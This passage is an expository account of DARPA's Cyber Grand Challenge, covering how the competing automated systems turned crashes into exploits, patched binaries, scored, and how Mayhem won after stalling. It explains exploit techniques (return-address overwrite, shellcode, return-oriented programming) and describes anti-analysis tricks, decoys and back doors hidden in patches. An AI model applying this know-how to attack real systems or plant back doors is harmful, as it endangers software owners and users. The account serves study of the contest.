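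By the end of the contest, Mayhem had found 67 percent of its bugs by fuzzing and 33 percent by symbolic execution. Brumley warns that these figures count only the method that finally found each bug. The symbolic executor often reached a promising part of the code and passed it to the fuzzer, which then found the bug. Stephens and colleagues measured the same pattern in Driller. Their experiment is better evidence of how much the combination added, because they also ran each method alone.

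Mayhem later underwent the kind of test Zalewski had asked for. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes how an engineer used Mayhem to look for bugs in objdump, a common tool for inspecting binaries. Others had already fuzzed its core library extensively, and fewer new bugs were being reported. Mayhem found more than ten new bugs in about 60 hours on one workstation. ForAllSecure sells Mayhem, so it had a reason to choose a flattering example, but the library's maintainer accepted the reports and fixed the bugs. In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which also used real software, a language-model system from the team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (2025) found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them previously unknown.

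### From a crash to a PoV

Suppose Driller has crashed the last-name program by sending the right number followed by 24 letter As. The first 20 As fill the buffer, and the last four overwrite the return address, which holds the location of the instruction to run after the program reads the name. The computer stores each A as the hexadecimal value 41, so the program tries to continue at address 41414141 and crashes because nothing is there.

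That crash would have been enough in the qualifier, but in the final Mechanical Phish had to turn it into control of two registers (Type 1) or a leak from the secret page (Type 2).

Mechanical Phish could turn a crash into a PoV without identifying the underlying flaw, such as the missing check on the length of the name. According to Team Shellphish, it needed to find out which registers and which parts of memory the input controlled at the moment of the crash, and how to set them to the right values. It used PovFuzzer and Rex for crashes, and Colorguard for leaks that caused no crash.

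PovFuzzer was the simpler of the two crash tools. It changed one byte of the input at a time, ran the program again and compared the registers. In the example, changing the first of the last four As to a B would move the crash from address 41414141 to 41414142. A few more runs would show that the last four bytes of the input set the instruction pointer. If PovFuzzer also found bytes that set a second register, it could build a Type 1 PoV that inserted the referee's values at those positions.

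Some programs crashed because they tried to read from an address the input controlled. In those cases, PovFuzzer pointed the address at the secret page and checked whether the program printed any of the page's contents.

PovFuzzer was fast because it only had to run the program normally, and it was a useful fallback when angr had a bug. But it failed if the program did anything complicated with the input, such as multiplying it by another value before it reached the register. It would also fail in the last-name example if the name controlled only the instruction pointer, because a Type 1 PoV requires control of a second register.

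### Solving for the crash

Rex could handle that case. It followed the crashing input through the program with symbolic execution, building formulas for the contents of the registers and memory. At the crash it stopped and tried a list of techniques, each adding conditions that described a different kind of successful attack. For each technique, it used the solver to look for an input that met both these conditions and those from earlier in the run, so a solution would keep the number 19,114,957 that had got the input past the first check.

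Rex could use its simplest technique when the input already controlled at least 20 bits of both the instruction pointer and another register. It then only had to solve for the bytes that would produce the referee's values.

Another technique used shellcode, a short piece of machine code that the attacker places in the input. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain it with a program almost identical to the last-name example. Two conditions are enough:

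- bytes 1 to 20 of the name = the shellcode
- bytes 21 to 24 of the name = the address of the shellcode

When the program finishes reading the name, it jumps back into the buffer and runs the attacker's instructions. These can load a value into any register, so the attack no longer depends on finding a second register that the input happens to control.

If an opponent's patched copy blocked instructions from running in that part of memory, Rex could try return-oriented programming, which strings together short fragments of the program's own code to do the attacker's work. If a program crashed while reading from an address in the input, and the crash was not yet useful, Rex could redirect the read to memory that the attacker had filled, let the program continue, and try to exploit the crash that followed.

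The referee revealed its values only after an attack had started, so Rex could not calculate the final input in advance. Shellphish therefore put a small constraint solver inside every PoV. Its main solver was too big, so the team adapted another, Boolector, to run on DECREE.

The solver also handled programs that required a response to random data. A program might print a multiplication such as 6,329 × 4,291 and continue only after receiving the answer, 27,157,739. Rex looked for conditions that linked the input to random data the program had already printed. The finished PoV read the printed numbers during the attack and solved for the response.

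The attack on the last-name program was now complete. The PoV would send the referee a list of the bits and the register it could control, and receive two values in return. It would write these values into the shellcode, then send the program the number 19,114,957, the shellcode in place of a name, and the address of the buffer. The program would jump into the buffer, load one of the referee's values into the register and jump to the other. It would crash there, and the referee would accept the PoV.

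### Leaks that cause no crash

A program can leak secret data without crashing, as servers with the Heartbleed flaw did. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss such a flaw, so Shellphish built Colorguard to look for leaks.

The people who wrote the contest programs seemed to prefer to disguise leaked data, for example by combining it with other values, so comparing a program's output with the secret page would have caught only the simplest cases. Colorguard instead replayed an input with all its bytes fixed and treated only the contents of the secret page as unknown. This produced a formula for everything the program printed. If a program added 7 to each secret byte before sending it, the formula would include that step, and a solver could reverse it. Colorguard used the solver to check whether four consecutive secret bytes could be worked out from the output alone. If they could,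 Colorguard built a Type 2 PoV.

Running this analysis on every input would have taken too long, so Colorguard examined only the inputs that AFL had marked as interesting. Shellphish knew that this would miss some leaks. Some programs also used the secret page for random numbers, which made almost all their output depend on it, so Colorguard ignored any expression that involved more than 13 secret bytes. The team chose this limit arbitrarily, but it was high enough to catch every leak in their examples and low enough to keep the search fast.

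### The techniques people chose in advance

Mechanical Phish searched for inputs automatically, but people had decided beforehand what it should do with a crash. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that working out how to exploit a particular crash can be extremely complicated, and that they did not try to design a general strategy. They drew up a list of four types of crash, based on what they expected to meet in the contest, and wrote several techniques for each:

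- The input overwrites the instruction pointer.
- The input controls an address that the program reads from.
- The input controls an address that the program writes to.
- The input overwrites a pointer to a table of function addresses.

A short list could cover many flaws because different mistakes lead to the same type of crash. An overflowing buffer, an index that is too large and use of memory the program has already freed can all give the attacker control of the instruction pointer. Mechanical Phish did not need a description of the mistake as long as the crash was of a familiar type, which helps explain how the machines could exploit flaws that the programs' authors had not known about.

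The same design makes it hard to say how much of a hacker's skill the system had. Driller could reach parts of a program that nobody had shown it, and Rex could calculate an input that no person had written. But the knowledge that overwriting a return address lets an attacker run shellcode came from Shellphish's members, who had years of experience in human contests. Mechanical Phish could apply this knowledge to a new program, though it could not add a technique to the list.

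### From over 40 crashes to 15 exploits

Mechanical Phish found crashes that it classed as exploitable in more than 40 of the final's 82 programs, but produced exploits for only 15. That was still the most of any machine, and the next best produced exploits for 11.

Part of the loss came from a single line of code that someone had accidentally left in PovFuzzer. The line was an assertion, which programmers use to catch mistakes by stopping a program if some condition does not hold. It made PovFuzzer reject any challenge set with more than one binary. Mechanical Phish depended on PovFuzzer to exploit those sets, so it could not attack any of them.

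Team Shellphish attribute the rest of the gap to faults in scheduling, which means deciding which of the system's tasks should run and when. They could not identify the exact cause, but they found other faults of the same kind. The software that managed their 64 computers could not start tasks fast enough to keep them all busy, and a workaround a few days before the final only partly solved the problem. Another component tried to download all the recorded network traffic every minute. It soon exceeded its time limit, so Mechanical Phish analysed traffic from only the first 15 rounds and lost a source of good inputs for AFL.

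The team had put off connecting the parts of its system until the last minute. DARPA's practice sessions lasted only about 30 minutes, or five rounds, too short to reveal faults that built up over a full contest. The Driller experiment could not have revealed them either, because it tested the search for crashes separately from the steps that followed.

It is uncertain how many exploits a faultless Mechanical Phish would have produced. The figure of 40 depends on which crashes the system classified as exploitable, and its techniques may not have worked on all of them. Brumley's results for Mayhem on ordinary software show an even steeper drop from bugs to exploits. In a survey of 37,391 programs for Debian, a version of Linux, Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs but built only 250 exploits that would open a shell, a command prompt from which an attacker can control the computer. That is less than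 2 percent, but it is not a success rate for building exploits, because many bugs give an attacker no control.

In their later account, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues partly blamed their method, as well as their mistakes. They concluded that automatic exploitation needs more than a "bag of techniques". A human attacker often uses a program's other functions first to arrange its memory so that the flaw will have the desired effect. Mechanical Phish started from the crash and could not go back and prepare the memory this way. For some flaws, it could succeed only if AFL had arranged the memory by chance.

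## How patches were made and tested

Price and colleagues judged each replacement binary (the patched version a machine submitted to run in place of the original) by the attacks it stopped and by whether it passed tests of functionality and performance. They needed these tests because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure.

### Testing that a patched program still worked

Everyone who wrote a contest program also had to supply a generator that could produce thousands of valid exchanges with that program. GrammaTech says the number could reach millions. Each exchange included the logic for checking the program's reply. A generator for the last-name program might send the number 19,114,957 and a name of up to 20 characters, then check that the program repeated the name. A patch that cut every name to ten characters would stop the overflow, but it would fail every test with a longer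 name.

The functionality score depended on the share of tests that a replacement passed, but fell faster than that share. In the qualifier, each replacement faced at least 1,000 tests. In the final, DARPA reserved the right to leave some tests out of the machines' recorded traffic. If a patch broke a feature that the test generator never used, the tests would not detect it.

The organisers measured performance while the tests ran. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives competitors formulas for estimating the results, which compare the patched program with a reference version:

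- running-time overhead = (new time ÷ reference time) − 1
- memory overhead = ½ × (new peak memory ÷ reference peak memory + new page faults ÷ reference page faults) − 1
- file-size overhead = (new size ÷ reference size) − 1

A page is a 4,096-byte block of memory, and a page fault here means roughly that the program has started using another page. If the tests took 50 seconds of processor time on the reference version and 52 seconds on the patched one, the running-time overhead would be 4 percent.

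The official reference was a version that a human expert had already patched. DARPA argued that this was fair, because a machine lost points only if its patch cost more than a defence known to work. Some extra cost was free:

| Measure | Free overhead in the qualifier | Free overhead in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10% | 5% |
| Memory | 10% | 5% |
| File size | 40% | 20% |

The organisers halved the allowances for the final to bring them closer to what industry expected of a defence that companies would readily adopt. They took those expectations from the rules of a Microsoft contest for new security techniques. File size had a larger allowance because only a quarter of its measured value counted.

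### Fixing one flaw or hardening the whole program

A targeted fix corrects a particular mistake, such as the missing length check in the last-name program. General hardening adds safeguards throughout a program without locating the mistake. It can protect against undiscovered flaws, but the extra checks run all the time and slow the program down.

Price and colleagues wanted the machines to make targeted fixes. They did not forbid hardening, but they thought applying well-known protections everywhere would do little to advance the field. They hoped the penalties for time and memory use would make such blanket hardening not worthwhile.

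Shellphish had built a targeted tool, CGrex, for the qualifier. Team Shellphish describe how it worked from an input that crashed the program:

1. Run the program on the input and find the instruction that crashes.
2. Work out how that instruction calculates the memory address it uses.
3. Insert code just before it that calculates the same address and checks whether the program may use it.
4. If it may not, exit cleanly.
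5. Repeat until none of the known inputs causes a crash.

CGrex found where the program crashed, which could be far from the mistake that caused the crash. In the last-name program, it would leave the unchecked copy alone and intervene only when the program was about to use a bad address. An attacker who supplied a valid address would probably have got past it. This weakness did not matter in the qualifier, where only crashes counted.

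At least one other team used a cruder method. When its system found a crash, it replaced the crashing instruction with a call to the exit function. The program then quit at that point whether or not the input was malicious. The patch still earned points for security because quitting did not count as a crash.

For the final, Shellphish planned a targeted method but did not finish it, partly because the team was short of people. Mechanical Phish instead applied the same set of general protections to every program. One of them encrypted return addresses:

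1. When the program starts, it picks a random number as a key.
2. Whenever a function begins, added code combines its return address with the key using XOR, an operation that flips some of the address's bits and restores them if repeated.
3. Just before the function ends, more added code repeats the operation and recovers the address.

If an attacker sends the last-name program 24 letter As, the last four overwrite the encrypted return address with 41414141. The program then decrypts this value, even though it never encrypted it. If the key were 5C3A91E7, the program would try to continue at 1D7BD0A6. It would still crash, so this protection would not have helped against the qualifier's test. But the attacker could not choose where the program went without knowing the key, so the attack would fail the final's Type 1 test.

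This code ran every time a protected function did, so the team looked for functions that did not need it. The team skipped any function that used no buffer. It also skipped any function that more than five others called, assuming that such a function was a standard utility and unlikely to contain a flaw.

Other protections were designed around the referee's rules. One tried to read from an address before the program jumped there, so that a bad address would crash the program before the instruction pointer changed. This would usually defeat a Type 1 attack, which had to cause the crash after the change. Another was meant to block Type 2 attacks by stopping the program from sending any four consecutive bytes of the secret page. As described, this filter compared outgoing data with the page, so a flaw that altered the bytes before sending them could probably still have leaked them.

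Xandra restricted where a function could return to. According to Davidson, it placed a one-byte marker after function calls. Before a function returned, added code checked for the marker at the return address and shut the program down if it was missing. An attacker could still redirect the program to any marked location, but not into the attacker's own data unless that data included the marker. To save time, Xandra left out the check where it could prove mathematically that a jump was safe.

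Xandra could also add targeted patches to these general defences. Rivals exploited 14 of its programs during the final but got past its defences only once, on one program for one round, so nearly all of the 14 must have been exploited before the defences were in place. This is good evidence that hardening stopped the attacks the machines had, many of which they had built for the original programs. It is weaker evidence that hardening would stop an attacker who studied the patched version.

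### Rewriting a program without its source code

In a binary, instructions refer to each other by address. Inserting one instruction moves everything after it, so any jump to the old addresses lands in the wrong place.

Shellphish had two ways around this. The simpler one, detouring, left the original code where it was, except for a few bytes that it overwrote with a jump to a new area at the end of the program. The new area held the replaced instructions, the added protection, and a jump back. This rarely broke anything, but the extra jumps slowed the program, and some stretches of code were too short to hold the first jump.

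The other method, reassembly, turned the whole binary back into assembly language, a readable form of processor instructions. It replaced the addresses with labels, inserted the new code and used a standard tool to recalculate all the addresses. The result was faster and smaller, but the method depended on recognising every address, and nothing in a binary marks whether four bytes are an address or an ordinary number. If a tool treated the number 19,114,957 in the last-name program as an address and adjusted it, the program would reject users who entered the right number.

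Xandra used a rewriting tool called Zipr. The conference paper *Zipr* explains that leading rewriters kept a copy of the original code inside the new program, which at least doubled the file size. Zipr did not need the copy, so Xandra could harden programs within the contest's limits. *Xandra*, an article by the system's builders, reports that the system placed first of the seven machines in security and second in availability, the score for functionality and performance.

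### How teams made room for hardening

The limits were hard to apply to the contest's programs because many were tiny. In a program that used only ten pages of memory, even a patch as small as a length check would increase memory use by 10 percent if it needed one more page. That was twice the increase allowed without penalty. Programs that ran very briefly had the same problem with processor time.

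The organisers dealt with this by padding each program with a PDF file and making the program calculate the file's checksum, a number derived from all its bytes. This made the original program larger and slower, so a small repair would increase its size and running time by a smaller proportion.

During the tests before the final, teams could discover that the padding was unnecessary and that removing it freed memory and processor time, which they then used for hardening. Many replacement binaries used much less memory or processor time than the originals, despite the added defences. Price and colleagues concluded that performance limits alone cannot force competitors to make targeted fixes to small programs.

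Shellphish also reduced overhead by optimising the programs it patched. Most of the sample programs had been compiled without optimisation, so they contained many wasted instructions. Mechanical Phish could remove some of these while reassembling a program, for example by keeping a value in a register instead of repeatedly fetching it from memory. The team reports that, as a result, its patches often added no net overhead. An owner would welcome a faster program, but these optimisations meant that a good performance score no longer indicated a small or precise repair.

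DARPA kept its measurements secret. This misled Trail of Bits in the qualifier, and teams still found the padding before the final. Price and colleagues later recommended telling competitors exactly what the organisers measure.

### Why so many of Mechanical Phish's patches failed

Mechanical Phish generated up to three replacements for each program. One used detouring, one used reassembly, and one used reassembly with unnecessary instructions removed. The last was the fastest but also the most likely to break the program. The system submitted this version whenever it could.

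Before the final, the Mechanical Phish team tested its patches on all the contest programs that DARPA had released, which it also recompiled with seven different compiler settings for more variety. Fewer than 2 percent of the patches broke a program or reduced its performance score below 85 percent, the team's threshold for withdrawing a patch. The team therefore decided against thorough testing during the final. Mechanical Phish only fed each patched program a few fixed inputs, such as the letter B or some blank lines, and checked that it did not crash.

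In the final, it produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenge sets (each a contest service made up of one or more binaries). It then withdrew 17 of the patches, 10 because they had broken the program and 7 because they had made it too slow. This 22 percent withdrawal rate was more than ten times the expected rate.

One likely reason is that the team estimated the failure rate on the same programs it had used to develop its methods. Recompiling a familiar program changes its instructions but not what it does. DARPA had also asked for more difficult programs in the final. A quick check with a few blank lines could not catch most of the new failures, because a program can handle blank lines without crashing and still answer real requests wrongly. The machine detected the damage only through DARPA's tests, after the patch was already in use and losing points.

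### Faults in the measurements

Some patches may have looked slow because of the way the contest measured them. In practice sessions, Shellphish's measurements of a patch differed from DARPA's by about 10 percent, twice the slowdown allowed without penalty, and DARPA's figures for the same patch varied from round to round. These discrepancies were another reason the team gave up on testing performance during the final.

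A larger problem was that each team's programs shared one computer. When Mechanical Phish patched a program called NRFIN_00066 in round 39, the performance scores of all its other patched programs dropped sharply for the next two rounds. In response, it withdrew all of those patches and lost points and protection. Members of Deep Red and CodeJitsu told Shellphish they had seen similar effects.

Team Shellphish describe this as a fault in the scoring, but DARPA took a different view. When a competitor complained before the final that an overloaded network filter had slowed all its programs, the agency refused to separate them, replying that real defenders also have to cope with heavy loads and competition for resources. Price and colleagues likewise treat such slowdowns as self-inflicted, and report that at least two teams significantly slowed their own services with flawed patches. A patch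 that overloads a shared computer is a bad patch, but the scoring penalised the other programs on that computer, so a machine that relied on the score would withdraw the wrong patches.

One team used this against its rivals. After capturing a program's secret bytes, its attack sent the program into an endless loop, which tied up the processor and could slow the victim's other programs. The organisers did not check whether the loops affected the scores.

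Teams received different availability scores even for unpatched programs. Every team started with identical copies and could not have a patch in place during a program's first round, so the availability scores for that round should have been the same. Five teams averaged between 99.71 and 99.85 percent, but Deep Red averaged 99.17 and Shellphish 98.24, 1.6 percentage points below the highest average. Team Shellphish calculate that swapping the best and worst averages would have closed a gap of 3.2 percent in total score, slightly more than the gap between second and third place.

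They attribute their low average to bad luck, because a team could not influence the score of a program it had not yet patched. Their experience with NRFIN_00066 gives a reason to doubt this. A new program ran on the same computer as the team's older, patched programs, and one of those could have slowed it down. The two teams with the lowest averages were among the three that reported interference between programs.

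Machines could also use network filters to block suspicious traffic. In the final, DARPA penalised the delay filters caused by measuring elapsed time as well as processor time. Elapsed time changes with small variations in how a computer schedules its work, and the organisers got repeatable results only after moving all their equipment from Linux to another operating system, FreeBSD. Competitors could not predict the penalty, and all but two avoided filters altogether.

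### Publishing every patch

DARPA gave all the other machines access to each replacement binary before it went into use, and took the program offline for a round while they examined it. The agency cited Shannon's maxim, the cryptographic principle that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system. A patch that merely moved a program's data around might defeat an attack written for the original, but a rival who could download the patch could adjust the attack. The organisers also hoped that machines would find new flaws that a patch accidentally introduced.

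They found no evidence that a machine ever exploited such a flaw. The patches may have had no such flaws, or rivals may not have looked very hard for them. The contest agreement allowed teams to include code that disrupted their opponents' analysis tools, and DARPA declined to protect teams from it.

Shellphish used this freedom to make its patched programs hard to analyse. Its patches checked whether they were running in QEMU, an emulator (software that imitates a computer) on which many analysis tools depend. The team had found a bug that made QEMU hang forever when taking the square root of a certain kind of malformed number, so it put that calculation in its patches. Other code created huge numbers of paths to overwhelm symbolic execution. Because of the QEMU trick, some of the patches broke DARPA's live visualisation of the final.

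Shellphish expected the same from others and did not dare to run its heavier tools on rivals' patches. It analysed the original programs thoroughly but checked the patched versions only briefly, to adjust its attacks for data that had moved. The team knew of no competitor that did more. However, Davidson's diagram of Xandra shows competitors' replacement binaries among the programs Xandra fuzzed. Another team also planted a decoy that succeeded, which shows that some machines did examine rivals' patches.

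### Decoys and back doors

*CGC Wrapup Video* (Wiens, 2017) describes how Deep Red's system, Rubeus, added a decoy to its patched programs in the form of a simple buffer overflow. The programs used an instruction that reports the processor type, and they could reach the flawed code only if the result did not match the contest's hardware. A rival that ran the patch in an emulator would find an easy flaw, but the referee's attacks on the real copy could never trigger it.

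Rubeus's decoy fooled several rival machines. In some cases a rival already had a working attack on a Rubeus program, then dropped it to attack the decoy and stopped scoring. Rubeus gained points for security even though the original flaw was still there. Such decoys, known as honeypots, are also a recognised defence outside the contest, but they do not repair flaws. Thompson (2018), in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, found that the code for deciding whether to expose the decoy appeared to contain a mistake, which crashed Rubeus's programs many times and lowered its availability score.

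Publishing the patches also allowed a machine to submit a rival's patch as its own. Some teams had complained about this before the final, and several responded by hiding back doors in their replacement binaries. A competitor that copied such a patch would also copy a secret way in that only the team that wrote it could use.

Shellphish put a back door in every patch it submitted. The back door opened when it received a particular four-byte sequence. It then sent a random 19-bit number and required an input whose SHA-1 hash, a fixed-length value computed from the input, began with 32 specific bits derived from that number. Finding such an input takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, too many for the few seconds that an attack could last. But there were only 2^19, or 524,288, possible numbers, so Shellphish could compute a matching input for each one in advance. At eight bytes each,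 these inputs would take up about 4 megabytes, within the 10 megabytes that DARPA allowed for an attack.

No machine ever used a rival's back-doored patch. The risk of back doors may have discouraged copying, or the machines may not have been built to use a competitor's work. The human teams that played against Mayhem a few days later did copy some of its patches.

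## The machine final: scores, strategy and a player that does nothing

In the final, every machine earned a separate score for each service in each round. A service was one of the 82 challenge sets, and about 15 were usually in play at once. Price and colleagues again multiplied availability, security and evaluation, as they had in the qualifier, but changed what security and evaluation measured. Davidson gives the formula on a scale from 0 to 400:

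score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how well the machine's copy of the service worked and how much time and memory it used.
- Security was 2 if no rival exploited that copy during the round, and 1 if at least one did.
- Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n was the number of rivals whose copies the machine exploited.

A machine's final total was the sum over all services and all 96 rounds. (Some accounts give 95 rounds, perhaps because DARPA's data number the first one as round 0.)

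Suppose the last-name program is in play and one machine has an exploit that works only on the original version. Three of its six rivals still run that version, including one that has done nothing since the contest began. If every running copy works perfectly, the scores for the round are:

| Player | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker, whose own copy is secure | 100 × 1 × 2 × (1 + 3/6) | 300 |
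| A victim with no attack of its own | 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 100 |
| The idle player, who is also a victim | 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 100 |
| A rival with a working patch and no attack | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 | 200 |
| A rival whose copy is offline for a round because it has just submitted a patch | 100 × 0 × 2 × 1 | 0 |

The idle player lost 100 points only because someone had an exploit. Otherwise it would have earned 200, the same as a rival with a perfect patch. An idle player would have scored nothing in the qualifier.

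Each hit earned this attacker about 33 points and took 100 from the victim, so an attack helped mainly by lowering a rival's score. fuzyll (2016), a pseudonymous security analyst who worked through DARPA's scoring data, puts the maximum score for the contest at 568,800 points, or 400 for each of 1,422 service-rounds (one service in one round). A machine could reach it only by exploiting all six rivals on every service in every round. If nobody had attacked or patched anything, all seven machines would have finished with about 284,400 points, more than any of them actually scored.

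### The standings

Team Shellphish published the totals and counted the attacks behind them. Each flag in this table is one successful attack on one rival's copy of a service in one round.

| System | Points | Flags captured | Services it exploited | Services on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
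| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

Mayhem scored only 14 percent more than Crspy, which came last. The ranking also had little to do with who attacked best. Mechanical Phish captured the most flags, exploited the most services and lost flags on the fewest services, yet it finished third. Galactica captured more than twice as many flags as Mayhem and finished fifth.

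Davidson ranks the machines separately on each part of the score. Mayhem was sixth of the seven in both security and evaluation, but first in availability. Xandra was second in availability and overall, and Crspy was last in both.

Mayhem's low rank for attacking understates its ability, because it captured almost all its flags in the first half of the contest and then stopped. In the first 49 rounds it exploited ten services to Mechanical Phish's six, but Mechanical Phish captured more flags, 206 to 185. Team Shellphish suggest that Mechanical Phish's exploits may have been more reliable.

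### Which services the machines could exploit

The machines exploited only 20 of the 82 services, so an unpatched copy of any of the other 62 earned the full 200 points in every round.

Successful attacks were also spread unevenly over the day. In fuzyll's round-by-round figures, the machines exploited five or six of the 15 active services in each of rounds 15 to 22. They exploited none in rounds 38 and 39, and one or two in each round from then until round 57.

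DARPA had based some of the services on famous flaws. One replicated the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that took down 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003. Dark Reading reports that six of the seven machines patched this replica and six produced a proof of vulnerability. Six also patched a replica of Heartbleed, but only one could exploit it. Davidson reports that the machines identified and patched both flaws, and a third from the mail program sendmail, in under five minutes.

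Exploits are better evidence than patches that a machine had found the flaw. Mechanical Phish applied the same general protections to every service it could, so a prompt patch from such a machine shows only that it hardened the program. The results therefore suggest that most of the machines could find the Slammer flaw, but do not show whether more than one found Heartbleed.

The sendmail flaw, known as Crackaddr, had become a standard test for analysis tools. Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016) reports that Mechanical Phish detected it in a compiled program during the final, in front of an audience. Walker, DARPA's programme manager, said that researchers were still reporting failures on it in 2015, and that he could not find a machine that solved even a heavily shortened version.

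### A player that does nothing

fuzyll also used the scoring data to calculate how a machine that never attacked or patched would have done, assuming perfect availability. In each round, this imaginary player received 100 points for any service that some machine had exploited on any rival, and 200 for each of the rest. It would have finished with 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000.

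Team Shellphish used a harsher assumption in their own calculation. Once any machine had exploited a service, they treated the idle player's copy as exploited in every later round, even if nobody attacked it again. The idle player still scored 255,678 and came third, 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish.

Both calculations depend on which attacks succeeded. fuzyll points out that some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched the service. Such attacks would have worked on an idle player but appear in the data as failures. Team Shellphish raise a similar possibility, that machines held back exploits because all their rivals were patched. They think this is unlikely to have happened often, since Mayhem patched only ten services, leaving plenty of original copies to attack.

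fuzyll also had to trust the organisers' scores, having been unable to audit them in full. Stortz (2017), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, noted that DARPA had not released the code it used to measure them.

Mayhem stalled around the middle of the contest, so its actual score can be used to test the calculation. From round 50 to the end, it scored 125,028 points, about 0.2 percent less than the 125,300 that fuzyll's imaginary player scored over the same rounds. Mayhem was running mostly unpatched services by then, so an attack that worked on the original version should have worked on Mayhem too. Hidden attacks are therefore unlikely to have distorted the second half much, but they remain possible in the first half, when Mayhem was still patching.

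fuzyll traces the result to the organisers' decision not to use the authors' own attacks in the final. If those attacks had run every round, and had worked, the idle player would have earned 100 points for every service and finished with 142,200. But fuzyll still considered the contest well designed, and thought the idle player's rank showed how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were.

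The rank depended on both. An unpatched copy kept full marks until someone exploited it, which the machines rarely did. On fuzyll's figures, five of the seven machines finished below a player that did nothing, so their own actions lost them more points than they gained. The total score is therefore a poor guide to how well a machine could hack. Flags and exploited services are a better measure of attacking, but they do not measure how much a machine's patches damaged its own services.

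### How Mayhem won after it stopped playing

ForAllSecure's team noticed the failure in the data that DARPA passed out through the air gap, according to Vamosi's interviews with several of the engineers in the company's podcast *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem was supposed to send some kind of attack against every service in every round, so when its traffic stopped, the team knew something was wrong. The machine was still drawing a lot of power, which suggested it was working on something.

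The engineers asked DARPA to reboot it. The organisers paused the game and audited their equipment, but found no fault in the hardware or the contest software. Walker refused the reboot because the contest was supposed to test full autonomy, and "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail". The engineers assumed they had lost and began giving away the T-shirts they had brought.

Sources differ on how long Mayhem was out of action. Defense One reports about half of the 96 rounds, while fuzyll mentions the last 30 or so. fuzyll's own figures fit the longer estimate better. Mayhem did not outscore the imaginary idle player in any round after 37, and Team Shellphish found that Mayhem's last flag capture came in round 49.

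By the end of round 37, Mayhem was 11,927 points ahead of the idle player. It gained 11,189 of those points in rounds 7 to 25, when the machines were exploiting the most services. Its lead shrank by only 385 points in the 58 rounds that remained after round 37.

The working machines could not catch up. From round 50 onwards, only Xandra scored more than the stalled Mayhem, and only by about 1,500 points. In those rounds, Galactica captured 333 of its 392 flags but scored about 2,300 points less than Mayhem.

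Alex Rebert, the team's captain, told Vamosi that the combination of the early lead and the scoring system had won the contest. Mayhem's unpatched services worked perfectly, so they earned nearly full marks for availability, and rivals had few exploits to use against them. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also conclude that Mayhem kept its advantage by defending passively.

Nobody has established why Mayhem stalled. Its builders kept few logs because they expected to run the system in the contest only once. Officials told them that Mayhem had been trying to submit work for rounds that were already over, which the referee rejected. Their best guess was that data arrived faster than Mayhem could process it and the backlog kept growing, perhaps because a disk in its main database was failing. One engineer thought the fault appeared only after the system had run for a certain time, and the team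 had never tested it for that long.

*A Look at Resilience Breakdowns of Human assisted Cyber Reasoning Systems* gives a different explanation, in which a bug made Mechanical Phish submit thousands of identical patches and Mayhem was overwhelmed trying to analyse them. Team Shellphish do report a bug that made their system submit extra patches, but they count only 107 submissions in the whole contest. Unless that count leaves out repeated submissions, it is far too low to support this explanation. In both explanations, Mayhem received more data than it could handle.

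The outage makes Mayhem's victory hard to interpret. Mayhem found flaws and exploited them well in the early rounds, but a human team would probably have restarted a stalled computer within minutes. The rules prevented Mayhem's builders from doing so, and Mayhem could not recover by itself. The scores did not show how serious the outage was, because a machine that had stopped responding earned almost as many points as one that was defending perfectly.

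### When a patch was worth a round offline

A machine that patched a secure service normally gave up 200 points while its copy was offline. Each later round in which the patch stopped an attack saved 100. Suppose p is the chance that a rival will exploit the service, and r is the number of exploited rounds the patch would then prevent. Patching pays on average only if

100 × p × r > 200, or p × r > 2

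If rivals were already exploiting a service, a machine that patched it lost fewer points, only 100 for the offline round, so the patch produced a net gain if it prevented more than one further exploited round. These figures assume that the patch works perfectly and that the machine has no attack of its own on that service. The actual loss could be larger, because a patching machine also had to suspend its attacks on the service for the round.

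Shellphish expected rivals to exploit about 70 percent of the services, based on the share of programs that the machines had crashed in the qualifier. Mechanical Phish was also exploiting a similar share of DARPA's practice programs. With a 70 percent chance of attack, a patch needs to prevent only about three exploited rounds to be worthwhile. The true share was 20 of 82 services, or 24 percent, which raises the requirement to just over eight rounds.

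A few hours before the final, Team Shellphish decided to patch everything. The team later called this "one of the worst strategies that we could have taken" and estimated that its system, Mechanical Phish, lost about 17,000 points in offline rounds alone.

Patching everything could still have paid off. fuzyll's total implies that machines exploited a service on at least one rival in 259 service-rounds, or about 13 rounds for each of the 20 services. A machine that patched all 82 services perfectly before the first attacks would have lost 16,400 points by patching and saved up to 25,900. Mechanical Phish's patches were far from perfect. In rounds 40 to 42 alone, after it withdrew its patches in response to the slowdown described earlier, it scored about 4,900 points less than an idle player.

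Price and colleagues argue that the best approach was to wait for a successful attack and then patch. Patching only the 20 services that needed it, once each, would have lost at most about 4,000 points. But the machines had trouble telling when a patch was needed. DARPA reported when a service crashed, but many crashes had nothing to do with a working exploit. Replaying the recorded traffic to look for attacks was also unreliable.

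Rebert said the ideal strategy required seeing one round into the future. Mayhem relied on clues instead. If it found a bug within seconds of starting its analysis, it patched the service on the assumption that rivals would find the bug too. According to Brumley, if a patch slowed the program by more than 5 percent, Mayhem might keep the original unless it detected signs of an attack.

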